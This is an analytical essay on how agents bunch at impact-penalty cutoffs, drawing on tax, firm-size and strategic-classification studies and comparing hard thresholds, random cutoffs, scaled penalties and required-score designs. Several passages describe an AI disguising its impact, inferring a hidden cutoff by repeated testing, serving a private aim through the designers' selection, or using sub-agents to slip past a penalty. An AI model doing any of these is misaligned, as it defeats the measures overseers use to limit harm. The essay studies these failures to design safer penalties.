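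Companies respond to limits too. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) found a bulge in the number of French firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. The United States, which didn't have these rules, had no such bulge.

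In Garicano and colleagues' model, more productive managers want larger firms, so staying at 49 employees becomes more expensive as productivity rises. They illustrate this with rules that add 1% to the cost of each worker, plus a fixed cost equal to 7% of one worker's wage. Some firms then stop at 49, and the least productive firm that crosses the limit goes straight to 60. In real data, the gap above the limit is only partly empty. The version published in 2016 estimates that the French rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would, so a fairly small penalty can produce a visible cluster. Unlike the firm with 60 employees, an agent under a hard threshold cannot accept a penalty and go past the limit.

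In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) quotes Steven Shorrock as saying that when a limited measure relates to efficiency, "the limit will be used as a target". Shorrock's example is the legal maximum on airline crews' working hours. Airlines now have to measure these hours, and they try to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible. Manheim suggests that crews may be more overworked than before. The efficiency condition corresponds to a rising frontier, since an airline gains from each additional hour. A salesperson whose bonus depends only on reaching a target has no such reason to continue past it.

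People can also react to a limit that they have misunderstood. Anagol, Davids and colleagues, in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, studied South African tax records around the income at which tax begins. This point is a kink, where the rate on additional income changes but the tax bill doesn't jump. Individuals and firms nevertheless appear to treat it like a notch, where the bill does jump. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, note that the usual methods of interpreting clusters of taxpayers around such points assume that people react to the true tax rate. Under the adversarial explanation, an agent's response depends on where it believes the cutoff is.

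These studies show that clusters form around known limits, but not that the adversarial explanation is better than the extremal one. A French firm pays nothing extra for growing from 30 employees to 49, so it also faces a penalty that is flat below the limit. To choose between the explanations, we need cases where they predict different results.

### Moving just far enough to pass

Computer scientists call the study of such responses strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. Contestant sees the rule and can alter a case before Jury judges it, but alterations take money or effort. Suppose a school favors applicants whose parents own many books, because the number of books predicts how well a child will do. Parents who learn of this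 can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with unread books.

In the formal game, Contestant receives 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Contestant leaves a case alone if it already passes. If it fails, Contestant moves it to the lowest-cost point that passes, provided the cost is less than 2. When moving further costs more, altered cases end up at the edge of what Jury accepts.

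Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with scores from 1 to 100, in which everyone with at least 50 is qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility and each point of score increase subtracts a third, so nobody raises a score by more than two points. With a pass mark of 50, unqualified applicants with 48 and 49 would raise their scores and pass. With a pass mark of 52, applicants with 50 and 51 move up to it, those with 49 stay where they are, and every decision is correct. If each score starts with one applicant, three end up at 52 and none at 50 or 51. Garicano and colleagues found the same pattern, a bulge next to a gap, in France.

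The two extra points on the pass mark are a safety margin against manipulation. Unlike a margin for random error, this one depends on how far an agent can shift its reading, and it needn't grow with the number of plans. Suppose an AI could lower any reading by 2 units at no cost without changing the true impact. With a cutoff of 9, it would choose a true impact of 11, which is in the catastrophic range. Lowering the cutoff to 7 would bring the true impact back to 9.

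Both papers assume that altering a case leaves the person's real qualifications unchanged, as with the unread books. An agent that picks a less disruptive plan to stay within the cutoff, however, really does reduce its impact. The adversarial explanation covers both this response and disguising a plan's impact, but only disguise makes the true impact larger than the measured impact.

In theory, designers could calculate the best rule if they knew what each alteration would cost the agent. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs of a special form, in which each case has one value as a starting point and another as a destination. The cost of moving is the destination's value minus the starting point's, or zero if that is negative. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best rule is then always a threshold, but calls it unrealistic that, for any two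 cases, changing one into the other must be free in at least one direction. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes the search for a global optimum as intractable.

Rough cost estimates can still help. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function based on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. Their method classified messages more accurately than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were substantially wrong. Designers of an impact measure would need similar estimates of how easily an agent could lower each part of the reading.

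### Cobra effects in an AI's objective

Designers can shape an AI's objective more directly than a government can shape a taxpayer's. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish adversarial effects by whether the regulator gives the agent an incentive. If so, they call the result a cobra effect, after the people who supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward. In a normal cobra effect, the agent interferes with the causes of the metric, as the breeders did. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only searches, and its search produces an extremal effect or makes a regressional one worse. In both cases the regulator has added its metric M to the agent's goal:

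G_after = G_before + M.

An AI trained on a task score minus an impact penalty fits this formula. G_before is the task score S(p), and M is zero for a permitted plan and −K for any other. When the agent searches the permitted plans for the highest score and picks one at the cutoff, it produces an extremal effect through a goal that the designers modified. The proxy's failure at that plan is therefore extremal, and it is also adversarial because the agent applies the pressure. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* also classifies extremal effects as cobra effects when an agent's selection produces them.

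The adversarial label fits an AI less well than it fits the cobra breeders. The breeders wanted money before anyone offered a reward, but an AI's designers may have chosen both the task score and the penalty. An agent with no other aims has no private interest for the penalty to restrain. The label fits better when someone adds a penalty to a system that already pursues another party's goal, as when a regulator imposes an impact limit on a trading system that a bank trained to maximize the bank's profits.

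In Manheim and Garrabrant's other group of adversarial effects, which needs no incentive, the agent knows what the regulator will select for and makes its own selection first. Suppose a contractor prepares several plans, and the designers will choose the one with the highest task score below the cutoff. The contractor also wants to sell concrete, so it includes extra concrete only in the plans that are likely to win. In the formal model, the regulator's metric is G_R + X, where G_R is its goal and X is an unrelated quantity. The agent selects for the product of X and its own goal, G_A. If X varies randomly around zero, this product is uncorrelated with G_A across all plans. But the regulator's selection favors plans with a high X, and among those a high product tends to mean a high G_A, so the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal.

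This kind of agent may prefer boundary plans only because the designers are likely to choose them. Its private aim could be harmful at any level of measured impact. Changing the penalty's slope wouldn't remove that aim, so the designers would also have to find out what the agent wanted.

One criticism of the taxonomy is that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Another is that the taxonomy defines adversarial effects in terms of agents but regressional and extremal effects statistically, which makes it hard to show that the categories exclude one another or cover every case. Manheim and Garrabrant accept much of this overlap in their definition.

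One proposal subdivides the category by whether an incentive has its maximum in the wrong place, or has the right maximum but pushes in the wrong direction somewhere on the way to it. In the running example, the cutoff of 9 has the first problem, because it makes a plan with an impact of 9 best for the agent while the designers prefer 4.64. This distinction doesn't show whether the agent is an adversary, which still matters for the repair, because hiding a cutoff can change the choices only of an agent that uses information about it.

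### Tests that separate the explanations

The table compares the four variants in their simplest forms. The regressional column assumes the task score is unrelated to impact, and the extremal column assumes exact readings and a rising score. In the causal column, some plans contain a step like refilling the drained lake.

| Test | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
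| Strengthen the search | Readings stay spread out | Readings approach the cutoff | More plans contain a step that lowers the reading | Readings approach the cutoff as agents respond better |
| Hide the cutoff | No change | Cluster remains if the search includes a filter | Plans that already contain such a step still pass | Cluster breaks up until agents infer the cutoff |
| Move the cutoff | Readings spread over the new range | Cluster moves when the search runs again | Readings may move, but true impact hardly changes | Cluster moves after agents learn of the change |
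| Add a slope below the cutoff | Readings fall without forming a cluster at the cutoff | Cluster leaves the cutoff if the slope is steep enough | Readings fall more than true impact does | Cluster leaves the cutoff if the slope is steep enough |
| Compare readings with true impact | Random differences, with true impact slightly higher on average | They agree | True impact is much higher for plans with such a step | They agree for real changes but not for disguises |

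Strengthening the search is a good way to check whether noise alone explains a cluster. It doesn't distinguish the extremal explanation from the adversarial one, because a better optimizer and a better-informed adversary both get closer to the cutoff.

A system can choose a plan just under a cutoff even if the program that generates its plans has no information about the cutoff. Suppose the program generates 178 plans with impacts drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 18. A separate filter removes every plan above 9, which leaves about 89, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. If score rises with impact, that plan has an expected impact of about 8.9, although no part of the system anticipates the filter or is designed to evade it.

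The result depends on whether the filter acts before or after the program chooses a plan. If the same program chooses its highest-scoring plan first, it submits one with an impact near 18, and the filter rejects it. An agent that submits a single plan just below 9 must have learned about the cutoff somehow, perhaps from penalties during training. This fits both the adversarial explanation and an ordinary optimizer that has learned its objective. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to find out whether the agent has aims beyond that objective.

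Pakistan's tax on companies provides a natural experiment in moving a cutoff. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* describes a rule under which large groups of firms paid the greater of 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover. The two taxes were equal when profit was 1.43% of turnover. In 2006, 2007 and 2009, reported profits clustered at this rate, and the excess was 4.44 times the number of firms ordinarily expected in an interval of about 0.2 percentage points. The government suspended the turnover tax in 2008, and the excess that year was only 0.02 times the expected number. In 2010 it doubled the turnover tax, which moved the point of equality to 2.86%, where the excess was 2.05 times the expected number.

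The cluster therefore depended on the rule and moved with it. The extremal and adversarial explanations both predict this, but they can differ in timing. A program that searches again with a new filter adjusts immediately, whereas people need time to learn about a change and respond. Mavrokonstantis and Seibold (2022) found that moving to a tax kink is harder for people than moving away from one, so an old cluster may disappear before a new one has fully formed. A trained AI may have a similar delay. If designers train an agent with a cutoff of 9 and then secretly lower it to 6, the agent may keep submitting plans with an impact near 9 until further training changes its behavior.

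Another Pakistani reform came close to testing a slope. In 2008, the government gave wage earners an alternative tax schedule that in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. Kleven and Waseem found that the clusters at the old notches vanished, and that the small clusters at some new kinks weren't statistically significant. In the running example, subtracting half a point per unit of impact below the cutoff would move the agent's choice from 9 to 4, where one more unit adds exactly half a point to the task score. A taxpayer and an optimizer should both respond this way, so the test supports the idea that incentives cause the cluster, but it doesn't show that an adversary is involved.

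Comparing measured impact with true impact can show whether agents hid their impact instead of changing it. For Pakistani wage earners, Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with the wages that employers reported, which are harder to falsify. They estimated that about two-thirds of the response to notches was a real change in earnings. By contrast, it is implausible that the firms at the minimum-tax kink changed only their real output, because a 1% change in the return to output would then have had to change output by about 133%.

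Waseem's explanation is that firms exaggerate their costs to reduce their reported profit. Once reported profit falls to 1.43% of turnover, further exaggeration saves no tax, because the firm is then taxed on its turnover. Many firms with different true profit rates therefore report the same rate. Similarly, an auditor who finds AI plans clustered at a reading of 9 cannot assume that their true impacts are 9.

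### Keeping the cutoff secret

Designers can try to keep agents from gaming a cutoff by concealing it. Manheim argues that this can work when people understand the goal but don't know exactly how the regulator will measure success. Secrecy weakens over time, though, because people can infer the rule from who receives rewards. Manheim therefore considers a secret metric most useful when the regulator uses it once and then changes it, as schools do with new exam questions each year.

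Hardt and colleagues likewise call secrecy "not a robust solution", since information can leak and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. An AI could learn a fixed cutoff quickly if it can test plans in a simulation. Suppose it knows that the cutoff lies between 7 and 9. Testing a plan with an impact of 8 shows which half of the range contains the cutoff. Each further test halves the remaining range, so after eight tests, far fewer than the number of attempts training usually involves, the agent knows the cutoff to within 0.01.

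Designers could prevent this by choosing the cutoff only after the agent has committed to a plan. Manheim calls this post-hoc specification, and warns that people may find it unfair and that it may invite corruption. Unfairness matters less for a software agent than for an employee. Delayed feedback is a more relevant problem because it makes a metric less effective at teaching agents what to do. An agent that never receives feedback about the cutoff can't learn from training which plans are acceptable.

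Hiding the cutoff also has no effect on the filtered search, because the program in that search already had no information about the cutoff. Someone who diagnosed adversarial Goodhart from the cluster alone might hide the cutoff from the program and find that the cluster didn't move.

### Drawing the cutoff at random

Randomization doesn't require the designers to keep the rule secret, because they can publish the range from which they will draw the cutoff. Suppose they draw it evenly from the range between 7 and 9 after the agent has made its choice. A plan with an impact i in that range then has a probability of (i − 7)/2 of exceeding the cutoff. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) models agents that respond to the average result over several possible rules. An agent of this kind maximizes

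2√i − K·(i − 7)/2.

At an impact of 7, one more unit adds 0.38 to the task score but K/2 to the expected penalty, so the agent gains nothing by going beyond 7 once K is above 0.76. Under a hard threshold K is far larger, so the agent stops at exactly 7. This plan scores 5.29 and does 2.45 of harm, for a net value to the designers of 2.84, compared with 1.95 at a known cutoff of 9. It is also 3 units from the start of catastrophe instead of 1.

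But a fixed cutoff of 7 would produce the same plan. Randomization only widens the safety margin, and the agent still chooses a plan at the edge of the range that is certain to avoid the penalty. If the filter operates inside the search after the designers have drawn the cutoff, this margin disappears. The search then produces a plan just below whichever cutoff they drew, with an average impact of about 8 and an average net value of 2.44.

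A severe penalty also makes unlikely cutoffs strongly affect the agent's choice. Suppose the cutoff has a 99% chance of being 9 and a 1% chance of being 1, and K is 1,000. At an impact of 9, the agent expects a score of 6 and a penalty of 10, so it prefers an impact of 1, which earns 2 with no risk of a penalty. It would choose 9 only if the chance of the stricter cutoff were below 0.4%. Designers who include a few very strict cutoffs to keep the agent uncertain may therefore make it nearly useless.

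Randomization can do more when the penalty is mild. Braverman and Garg proved that, under certain simple assumptions about the effort of changing a score, the most efficient random rule leaves nobody with a reason to change theirs. Efficiency means accuracy minus the effort that qualified applicants spend changing their scores. In their example with scores from 1 to 100, Jury could reject everyone below 49, accept a score of 49 with probability one-third and a score of 50 with probability two-thirds, and accept everyone above 50. The higher chance of acceptance from each extra point then doesn't outweigh the effort of gaining it.

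With one applicant per score, this random rule makes an average of two-thirds of a mistake per hundred applicants and causes no wasted effort. The fixed pass mark of 52 makes no mistakes, but the applicants with 50 and 51 together spend 1 unit of effort to reach it, so the random rule is slightly more efficient. This result holds only when small differences in the chance of acceptance are worth little, but under a hard impact threshold, even a small chance of exceeding the cutoff outweighs any gain in task score.

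Random rules also require commitment. Once applicants stop altering their scores, Jury would make fewer mistakes with an ordinary pass mark of 50. But if applicants expect Jury to switch, they have a reason to alter their scores again. The impact designers would be similarly tempted to make an exception if an agent submitted a useful plan with an impact of 8 and they drew a cutoff of 7.5. The plan is worth 2.46 to them and isn't catastrophic, so they lose by rejecting it. But an agent that expects exceptions has less reason to stop at 7. An automatic rule that nobody can override would solve this, and it would be easier to adopt for software than for a university's admissions office.

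Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the scores instead, because restricting the information Jury receives may be easier than making it follow a random rule. For impact cutoffs, this works only if the noise is added after the agent has committed to a plan. Suppose designers keep a fixed cutoff of 8 and then add a random amount between −1 and 1 to the reading. The chance of passing is the same as with a cutoff drawn evenly between 7 and 9, and the agent again settles at 7. If the agent sees the noisy readings before choosing, it can select the plans with the largest underestimates, as in regressional Goodhart.

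None of these methods prevents an agent from lowering its reading by disguising its impact. In the earlier example, where each unit removed from the reading lowered the agent's task score by 0.2, a random cutoff between 7 and 9 would leave the true impact at 25, just as a lower fixed cutoff did. The agent would remove 18 units instead of 16, and its score of 6.4 would still be higher than the 5.29 from an honest plan with an impact of 7.

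Designers would do better to randomize what they measure. Manheim notes that uncertain weights on the parts of a metric can make gaming less worthwhile, although random weights also match the true goal less closely. For the drained lake, designers could wait until the plan is final and then randomly choose to measure either the water level or the number of living fish. Refilling the lake would let the plan pass the water measurement but not the fish count. If both measurements were equally likely and the penalty for failing were severe, draining the lake would no longer be worth the risk.

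## Changing the penalty or the task so that plans stop short of the cutoff

Hiding or lowering a cutoff changes where the penalty begins, but every plan that is sure to stay under the cutoff still has a penalty of zero. If the lack of any difference in penalty between these plans causes the problem, designers can penalize impact from the first unit. They can also change the task so that the agent looks for the plan that completes the job with the least impact.

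### Penalties that begin at the first unit

With a scaled penalty of λ per unit of impact, the agent in the running example maximizes 2√i − λi. It stops where one more unit adds as much to the penalty as to the task score, so 1/√i = λ, or

i = 1/λ².

A penalty of 0.5 per unit leads to an impact of 4 and a net value of 3.20, close to the best possible value of 3.23. With this penalty, more search brings the agent closer to an impact of 4 rather than to the cutoff. But any penalty below 0.316 ends in catastrophe. For example, a penalty of 0.2 leads to an impact of 25.

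Designers can also keep the hard cutoff at 9 and add a penalty that rises steadily with impact below it. If the penalty rises by 0.2 per unit, the agent still chooses 9, because the last unit before the cutoff adds 0.33 to the task score. The agent stops short of the cutoff only if the penalty rises faster than the task score does there, a rate known as the cutoff's shadow price.

A third design is a logarithmic barrier, which numerical analysts use to keep a search inside a permitted region. It adds w·log(9 − i) to the task score, where w is a positive weight. This term falls without limit as the impact approaches 9, so the agent always stops short of the cutoff. The best plan satisfies

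1/√i = w/(9 − i),

which gives an impact of 6.46 at a weight of 1 and 8.70 at a weight of 0.1. The distance to the cutoff equals w divided by the slope of the task score. If the task score were a thousand times steeper, the distance at a weight of 1 would shrink from 2.54 to 0.003, so a barrier doesn't guarantee a margin of any particular size.

The table compares these designs, and its last column gives the agent's choice if the task score doubles to 4√i.

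| Penalty | Impact | Net value | Impact if the score doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff at 9 | 9 | 1.95 | 9 |
| 0.5 per unit | 4 | 3.20 | 16 |
| 0.2 per unit | 25 | catastrophe | 100 |
| 0.2 per unit and cutoff at 9 | 9 | 1.95 | 9 |
| 0.5 per unit and cutoff at 9 | 4 | 3.20 | 9 |
| Barrier, weight 1 | 6.46 | 3.00 | 7.62 |
| Barrier, weight 0.1 | 8.70 | 2.11 | 8.85 |

A scaled penalty of 0.5 is nearly ideal for the original task, but it fails once the score at each impact is 58% higher. Scores could rise that much because the task is worth more, or because a more capable agent finds better plans with the same impact. A scaled penalty on its own therefore gives less protection as the agent improves. Adding the cutoff at 9 limits the damage without changing the agent's choice on the original task.

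How the penalty grows with impact also matters. A penalty of 0.05i² equals the true harm and leads to the ideal plan for both tasks, with impacts of 4.64 and 7.37. Setting its weight wrong also changes the plan less. Halving the weight raises the agent's chosen impact on the original task from 4.64 to 7.37, while halving the ideal scaled penalty of 0.464 raises it to 18.6. But to choose a squared penalty, designers must already know roughly how harm grows with impact.

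### Reaching useful plans before catastrophic ones

In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, TurnTrout compared a constraint with a scaled penalty by asking which plans an agent would choose as its impact allowance R grows. Under the constraint, R is the cutoff. Under the scaled penalty, the agent maximizes utility minus impact/R, so λ is 1/R. In both cases, a larger R lets the agent choose plans with more impact. The post divides the possible values of R by which plan is best, and calls this division a "partition".

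In the earlier job example, an hour of mowing pays 20 dollars and a four-hour newspaper route pays 45 dollars. Under the constraint, the route becomes the best job as soon as someone has four hours. Under the scaled penalty, it becomes the best job only if that person values an hour at less than 8.33 dollars, because it pays 25 dollars more than mowing and takes three more hours. The choice depends on this extra pay per extra hour, not on the route's average pay of 11.25 dollars an hour.

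Suppose we add a job that pays 22 dollars for two hours. It is the best job for someone with two or three hours, so it appears in the constrained partition. It never appears in the scaled one, because anyone who would work a second hour for two dollars would do even better with the newspaper route. Lemma 3 in the post generalizes this to say that every plan in the scaled partition also appears in the constrained partition, in the same order, but some plans in the constrained partition are missing from the scaled one.

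The lemma shows that if no catastrophe comes before a given reasonable plan under the constraint, none comes before it under the scaled penalty. But under the scaled penalty, the agent may skip the reasonable plan. Suppose a timid plan scores 0.3 with an impact of 1, a reasonable plan scores 0.4 with an impact of 4, and a catastrophic plan scores 1 with an impact of 10. As R grows, the agent switches from the timid plan straight to the catastrophic one at R = 12.9, because the reasonable plan would not beat the timid one until R = 30.

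Designers therefore want a gap between the values of R that lead to good plans and those that lead to catastrophes. TurnTrout calls a partition α-buffered if the first catastrophe appears at a value of R at least 1 + α times as large as the value by which a satisfactory plan has appeared. Theorem 11 gives a way to guarantee this without listing all the plans. For utilities between 0 and 1, its stronger version requires

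[(I_cat − I_sat)/I_sat] × [(u_high − u_low)/(1 − u_low)] ≥ 1 + α.

Here I_cat is the lowest impact of any catastrophic plan, and I_sat is the highest impact of any undominated satisfactory plan. The satisfactory plans have utilities between u_low and u_high.

For example, let satisfactory plans have utilities from 0.4 to 0.7 and impacts of at most 1, and let catastrophes begin at an impact of 10. Once R exceeds 1/0.3 = 3.33, the plan with a utility of 0.7 beats every plan with a utility below 0.4, even one with no impact. A catastrophic plan has at most 0.6 more utility than a satisfactory one and at least 9 more units of impact, so it can't beat one until R exceeds 9/0.6 = 15, which is 4.5 times the first threshold.

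The post describes this case as 4.5-buffering, but by its own definition 1 + α = 4.5, so it should be 3.5-buffering. One of the post's exercises applies the definition correctly, with utilities from 0.5 to 0.7 and the same tenfold difference in impact. There, 1 + α = 3.6, and the post gives the answer as 2.6-buffering. The error doesn't affect the argument, because TurnTrout thought even 2-buffering was probably more than enough.

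TurnTrout prefers the scaled form partly because it tends to place catastrophes farther along the partition. Whether it also widens the relative gap between reasonable plans and catastrophes depends on the task. Suppose a reasonable plan has a utility of 0.9 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophe has a utility of 1 and an impact of 10. Under the scaled penalty, the agent chooses the reasonable plan from R = 1.11 and the catastrophe only from R = 90, a factor of 81, compared with 10 under the constraint. In the running example, where the score keeps rising, an agent under the scaled penalty reaches an impact of i at R = √i. R has to rise by only 47% to take the agent from the ideal plan at 4.64 to a catastrophe at 10, compared with 115% under the constraint. Theorem 11 gives no guarantee there, because the score has no maximum. The scaled form is safest for tasks that an agent can nearly complete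 at low impact, which are also the tasks where an agent under a hard threshold gains least by going to the cutoff.

### Whether a large enough score should buy impact

Donald Hobson raised the case of a plan with enormous impact and even greater utility. This is an objection to every scaled penalty, because a large enough score outweighs any penalty per unit of impact. TurnTrout replied that the utilities in his setup are bounded, and that a partition that satisfies Theorem 11 is safe anyway. He conceded that the buffer is simpler under a constraint, where designers only have to compare the impact of the first catastrophe with that of the first reasonable plan. He also mentioned "good theoretical reasons not to use constraints", apart from computational ones, but did not state them in the exchange. Apart from the placing of catastrophes, the only reason the post gives for the scaled form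 is that it captures diminishing returns.

Bounding the score answers Hobson only if the bound is low enough relative to the penalty. Suppose the task score in the running example can never exceed 10. The penalty must then be at least 1 per unit of impact to make every plan with an impact of 10 or more worse than doing nothing, whatever its score. At that rate the agent chooses an impact of 1 and a plan worth 1.95 to the designers, which is no more than they get with a hard cutoff at 9. A lower penalty would also be safe with this score curve, but the designers would have to know the curve.

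Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, defend constraints for deep learning in general. They argue that a fixed penalty turns a requirement into something that a system may trade against task performance, and that nobody then knows until after training whether the system meets the requirement. They also give an example in which no fixed penalty leads to the constrained solution. Rewritten with a task score, a plan of impact i between 0 and 1 scores

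1 − √(1 − i²),

so each additional unit of impact adds more than the last. With a cutoff of 0.5, the agent chooses 0.5. With a scaled penalty below 1 per unit, it chooses the maximum impact of 1, and with a penalty above 1 it chooses 0. No penalty leads to 0.5.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties rather than constraints for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold, since a hard limit would draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. With impact penalties, avoiding catastrophe is a requirement, but limiting lesser harm is a preference, because designers who care about it would still accept some for a better result. That favors a penalty that rises with impact below the cutoff, together with a hard limit at the cutoff. Hobson's objection then applies only to plans that aren't catastrophic.

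Some researchers rank such requirements in strict order of priority instead of weighting them in a formula. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that maximize one reward and then, among the policies that do so, maximize a second, and used them to impose safety constraints. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) suggests that the first objective could be to keep an AI system in a sandbox or restrict its influence, but warns that this ordering suits only objectives that people can't trade off. A hard threshold already puts staying below the cutoff first and the task score second, but it doesn't include reducing harm below the cutoff as an objective.

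### Choosing the size of the penalty

A slope again requires designers to set an exchange rate between impact and task score, which hard thresholds were meant to avoid. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes how this rate can be understood as the shadow price of an implied limit. In the running example, a scaled penalty of 0.333 leads to the same plan as a cutoff of 9. Designers who choose a rate therefore also choose a limit, but they can't tell which limit unless they know the frontier.

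In practice, they would probably lower λ in steps, and a single step may skip the range that is both safe and useful. In the running example, steps of 0.1 work well at first. The impact is 2.8 when λ is 0.6, 4 at 0.5 and 6.25 at 0.4. At 0.3 it is 11.1, which causes the catastrophe. Smaller steps would help here, but not in the example from Ramirez and colleagues, where the agent jumps from no impact to maximum impact however small the step.

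Ramirez and colleagues measured this burden by training a neural network with at least half of its connections removed. Finding a suitable penalty took two initial training runs and five more, whereas a method that adjusts the penalty during training needed only one run. In two comparisons, such a method added about 5% and under 2% to the time of each run. They also note that a penalty that works for one network or dataset may fail on another, while a limit keeps its meaning. A bad trial with a neural network wastes some computing time, but one with a powerful agent could be the catastrophe that the penalty was meant to prevent.

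TurnTrout recommends starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time. This gives the relative buffer a concrete unit, which it needs because a proof that catastrophes are far from reasonable plans doesn't establish that R = 1 is safe. The procedure still relies on designers to stop when the results are good enough. A hard cutoff makes it easier to recover if they go too far. With a cutoff at 9, the designers who lowered the penalty from 0.4 to 0.3 would get a boundary plan worth 1.95 instead of a catastrophe, and could go back to 0.4.

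Sloped penalties also discourage good side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* gives the example of an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing something else. The agent should do it, but an impact penalty gives it a reason not to. Under a hard threshold, an agent with unused allowance would be indifferent. This is an advantage of a hard threshold, though a small one for an agent that uses its whole allowance for the task.

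### Requiring a score and minimizing impact

Designers can avoid the exchange rate by reversing the problem. They state how well the agent must do the task, and the agent looks for the plan with the least impact that does it:

minimize I(p) subject to S(p) ≥ s,

where s is the required score. Naiff and Goel describe the aim of low-impact AI in much the same way, as achieving something while doing as little as possible. They relate it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, and do nothing else.

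In the running example, a required score of 4 leads to an impact of 4 and a net value of 3.20, the same as a scaled penalty of 0.5. If the agent becomes more capable and finds plans with twice the score at each impact, the scaled penalty leads to an impact of 16, while the required score leads to an impact of 1. More search also lowers the impact under a required score. Suppose the agent finds plans that meet the requirement and have impacts spread evenly between 4 and 9. The lowest impact averages 6.5 with one such plan, 4.56 with eight and 4.06 with 89. Under a hard threshold, the same increase in search would have raised the impact to the cutoff.

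The designers still have to choose the required score s. If s is above 6.32, only a catastrophic plan can meet it, and the agent would carry that plan out. If the designers also keep the cutoff at 9, no permitted plan scores more than 6, so the agent can report that a required score of 7 is impossible instead of carrying out a catastrophic plan to reach it.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) sets the requirement relative to the best possible performance. The agent first works out how well it could do the task if it ignored side effects. It may then give up a certain amount of that performance, called the slack, to reduce them. The longer version, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), illustrates this with a robot that pushes a box across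 a room and dirties a rug on the shortest route. Time and cleaning costs have different units, and with slack the designers don't have to convert one into the other.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. They take the best expected reward when every action is allowed and subtract the best expected reward when actions with side effects are ruled out. If the robot needs 10 seconds to reach its goal across the rug and 14 seconds to go around it, the slack is 4 seconds. If it can't reach its goal without crossing the rug, no slack is enough. For such cases, they also let a person make small changes to the room, which can remove the unavoidable side effects.

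Measuring slack from the best possible score is risky for a very capable agent. Suppose plans in the running example can have impacts up to 100, so the best score is 20. A slack of 2 then requires a score of 18 and an impact of 81. If the designers apply the cutoff of 9 first, the best score is 6, and the same slack leads to an impact of 4. Saisubramanian and colleagues don't face this problem because they limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) later applied slack to side effects that arise from interactions among several agents.

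Reversing the problem still produces boundary plans, because the agent now settles at the lowest acceptable score. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that their method uses all of the slack even when the last part barely reduces side effects. In their illustration, giving up a quarter of the best reward leaves an expected side-effect penalty of 3, and giving up half reduces it to zero. The agent gives up half, although many users might prefer to keep the extra quarter. If a robot takes twice as long to keep a little dust off a rug, the user loses some convenience, but that is usually better than a failure at an impact limit.

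### Pressure on the impact reading

A drawback of minimizing impact is that the agent searches for low readings, including those that are low by mistake. This is not very serious when the errors are random. Under a cutoff of 9, the earlier search through 2,000 plans with normal errors almost always ended in catastrophe. If the agent instead minimizes the reading subject to a required score of 4, the winning plan typically has a reading of about 1.9 and a true impact of about 4.4, and the chance of catastrophe is negligible. A plan with an impact of 10 would win only if its impact were underestimated by about 8. The error is now in the quantity that the agent optimizes, which is the case Garrabrant called benign.

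With the power-law errors from the same discussion, the chance of catastrophe is about 8%. It rises with further search because rare, very large errors increasingly determine which plan is chosen.

Systematic errors are more dangerous, as in the chemical plant where the reaction that produces the least waste is the toxic one. Under a hard threshold, the agent would have no reason to prefer that reaction unless it allowed more production. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* says that no choice of λ solves the problem, because a high λ makes the agent shut the plant down and a lower one still risks toxic waste.

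Saisubramanian and colleagues tested slack with agents that learned to predict side-effect penalties from human feedback, in simulations of box-pushing and of driving past pedestrians and puddles. The agents minimized the predicted penalty, and the harm that remained came from what the prediction had missed. Corrections from a person who watched the agent needed the least data. Random questions and strict approval of individual actions greatly reduced side effects after 500 samples. Lenient approval, in which the person objected only to severe side effects, did worse because the agent learned nothing about mild ones. Demonstrations didn't always work, even when there were more of them, partly because they gave no information about situations the demonstrator never entered.

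An impact measure based on the agent's own abilities may miss impact that comes through a sub-agent. According to Naiff and Goel, building a sub-agent can get around a penalty on gaining abilities, but not a penalty on losing them. An agent that minimizes its measured impact has a reason to look for this loophole even when a plan that doesn't use it would stay well below the cutoff.

A steeper slope also gives the agent more reason to disguise its impact. Suppose the agent can lower its reading by one unit, without reducing the true impact, by giving up 0.4 in task score. This isn't worthwhile under a hard cutoff of 9, where the shadow price is only 0.33, but under a scaled penalty of 0.5 the agent lowers its reading to zero and raises its true impact from 4 to 6.25. That is still less than the boundary plan's impact of 9, so the slope remains the better design here, but the reading no longer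 indicates how much the plan changes the world.

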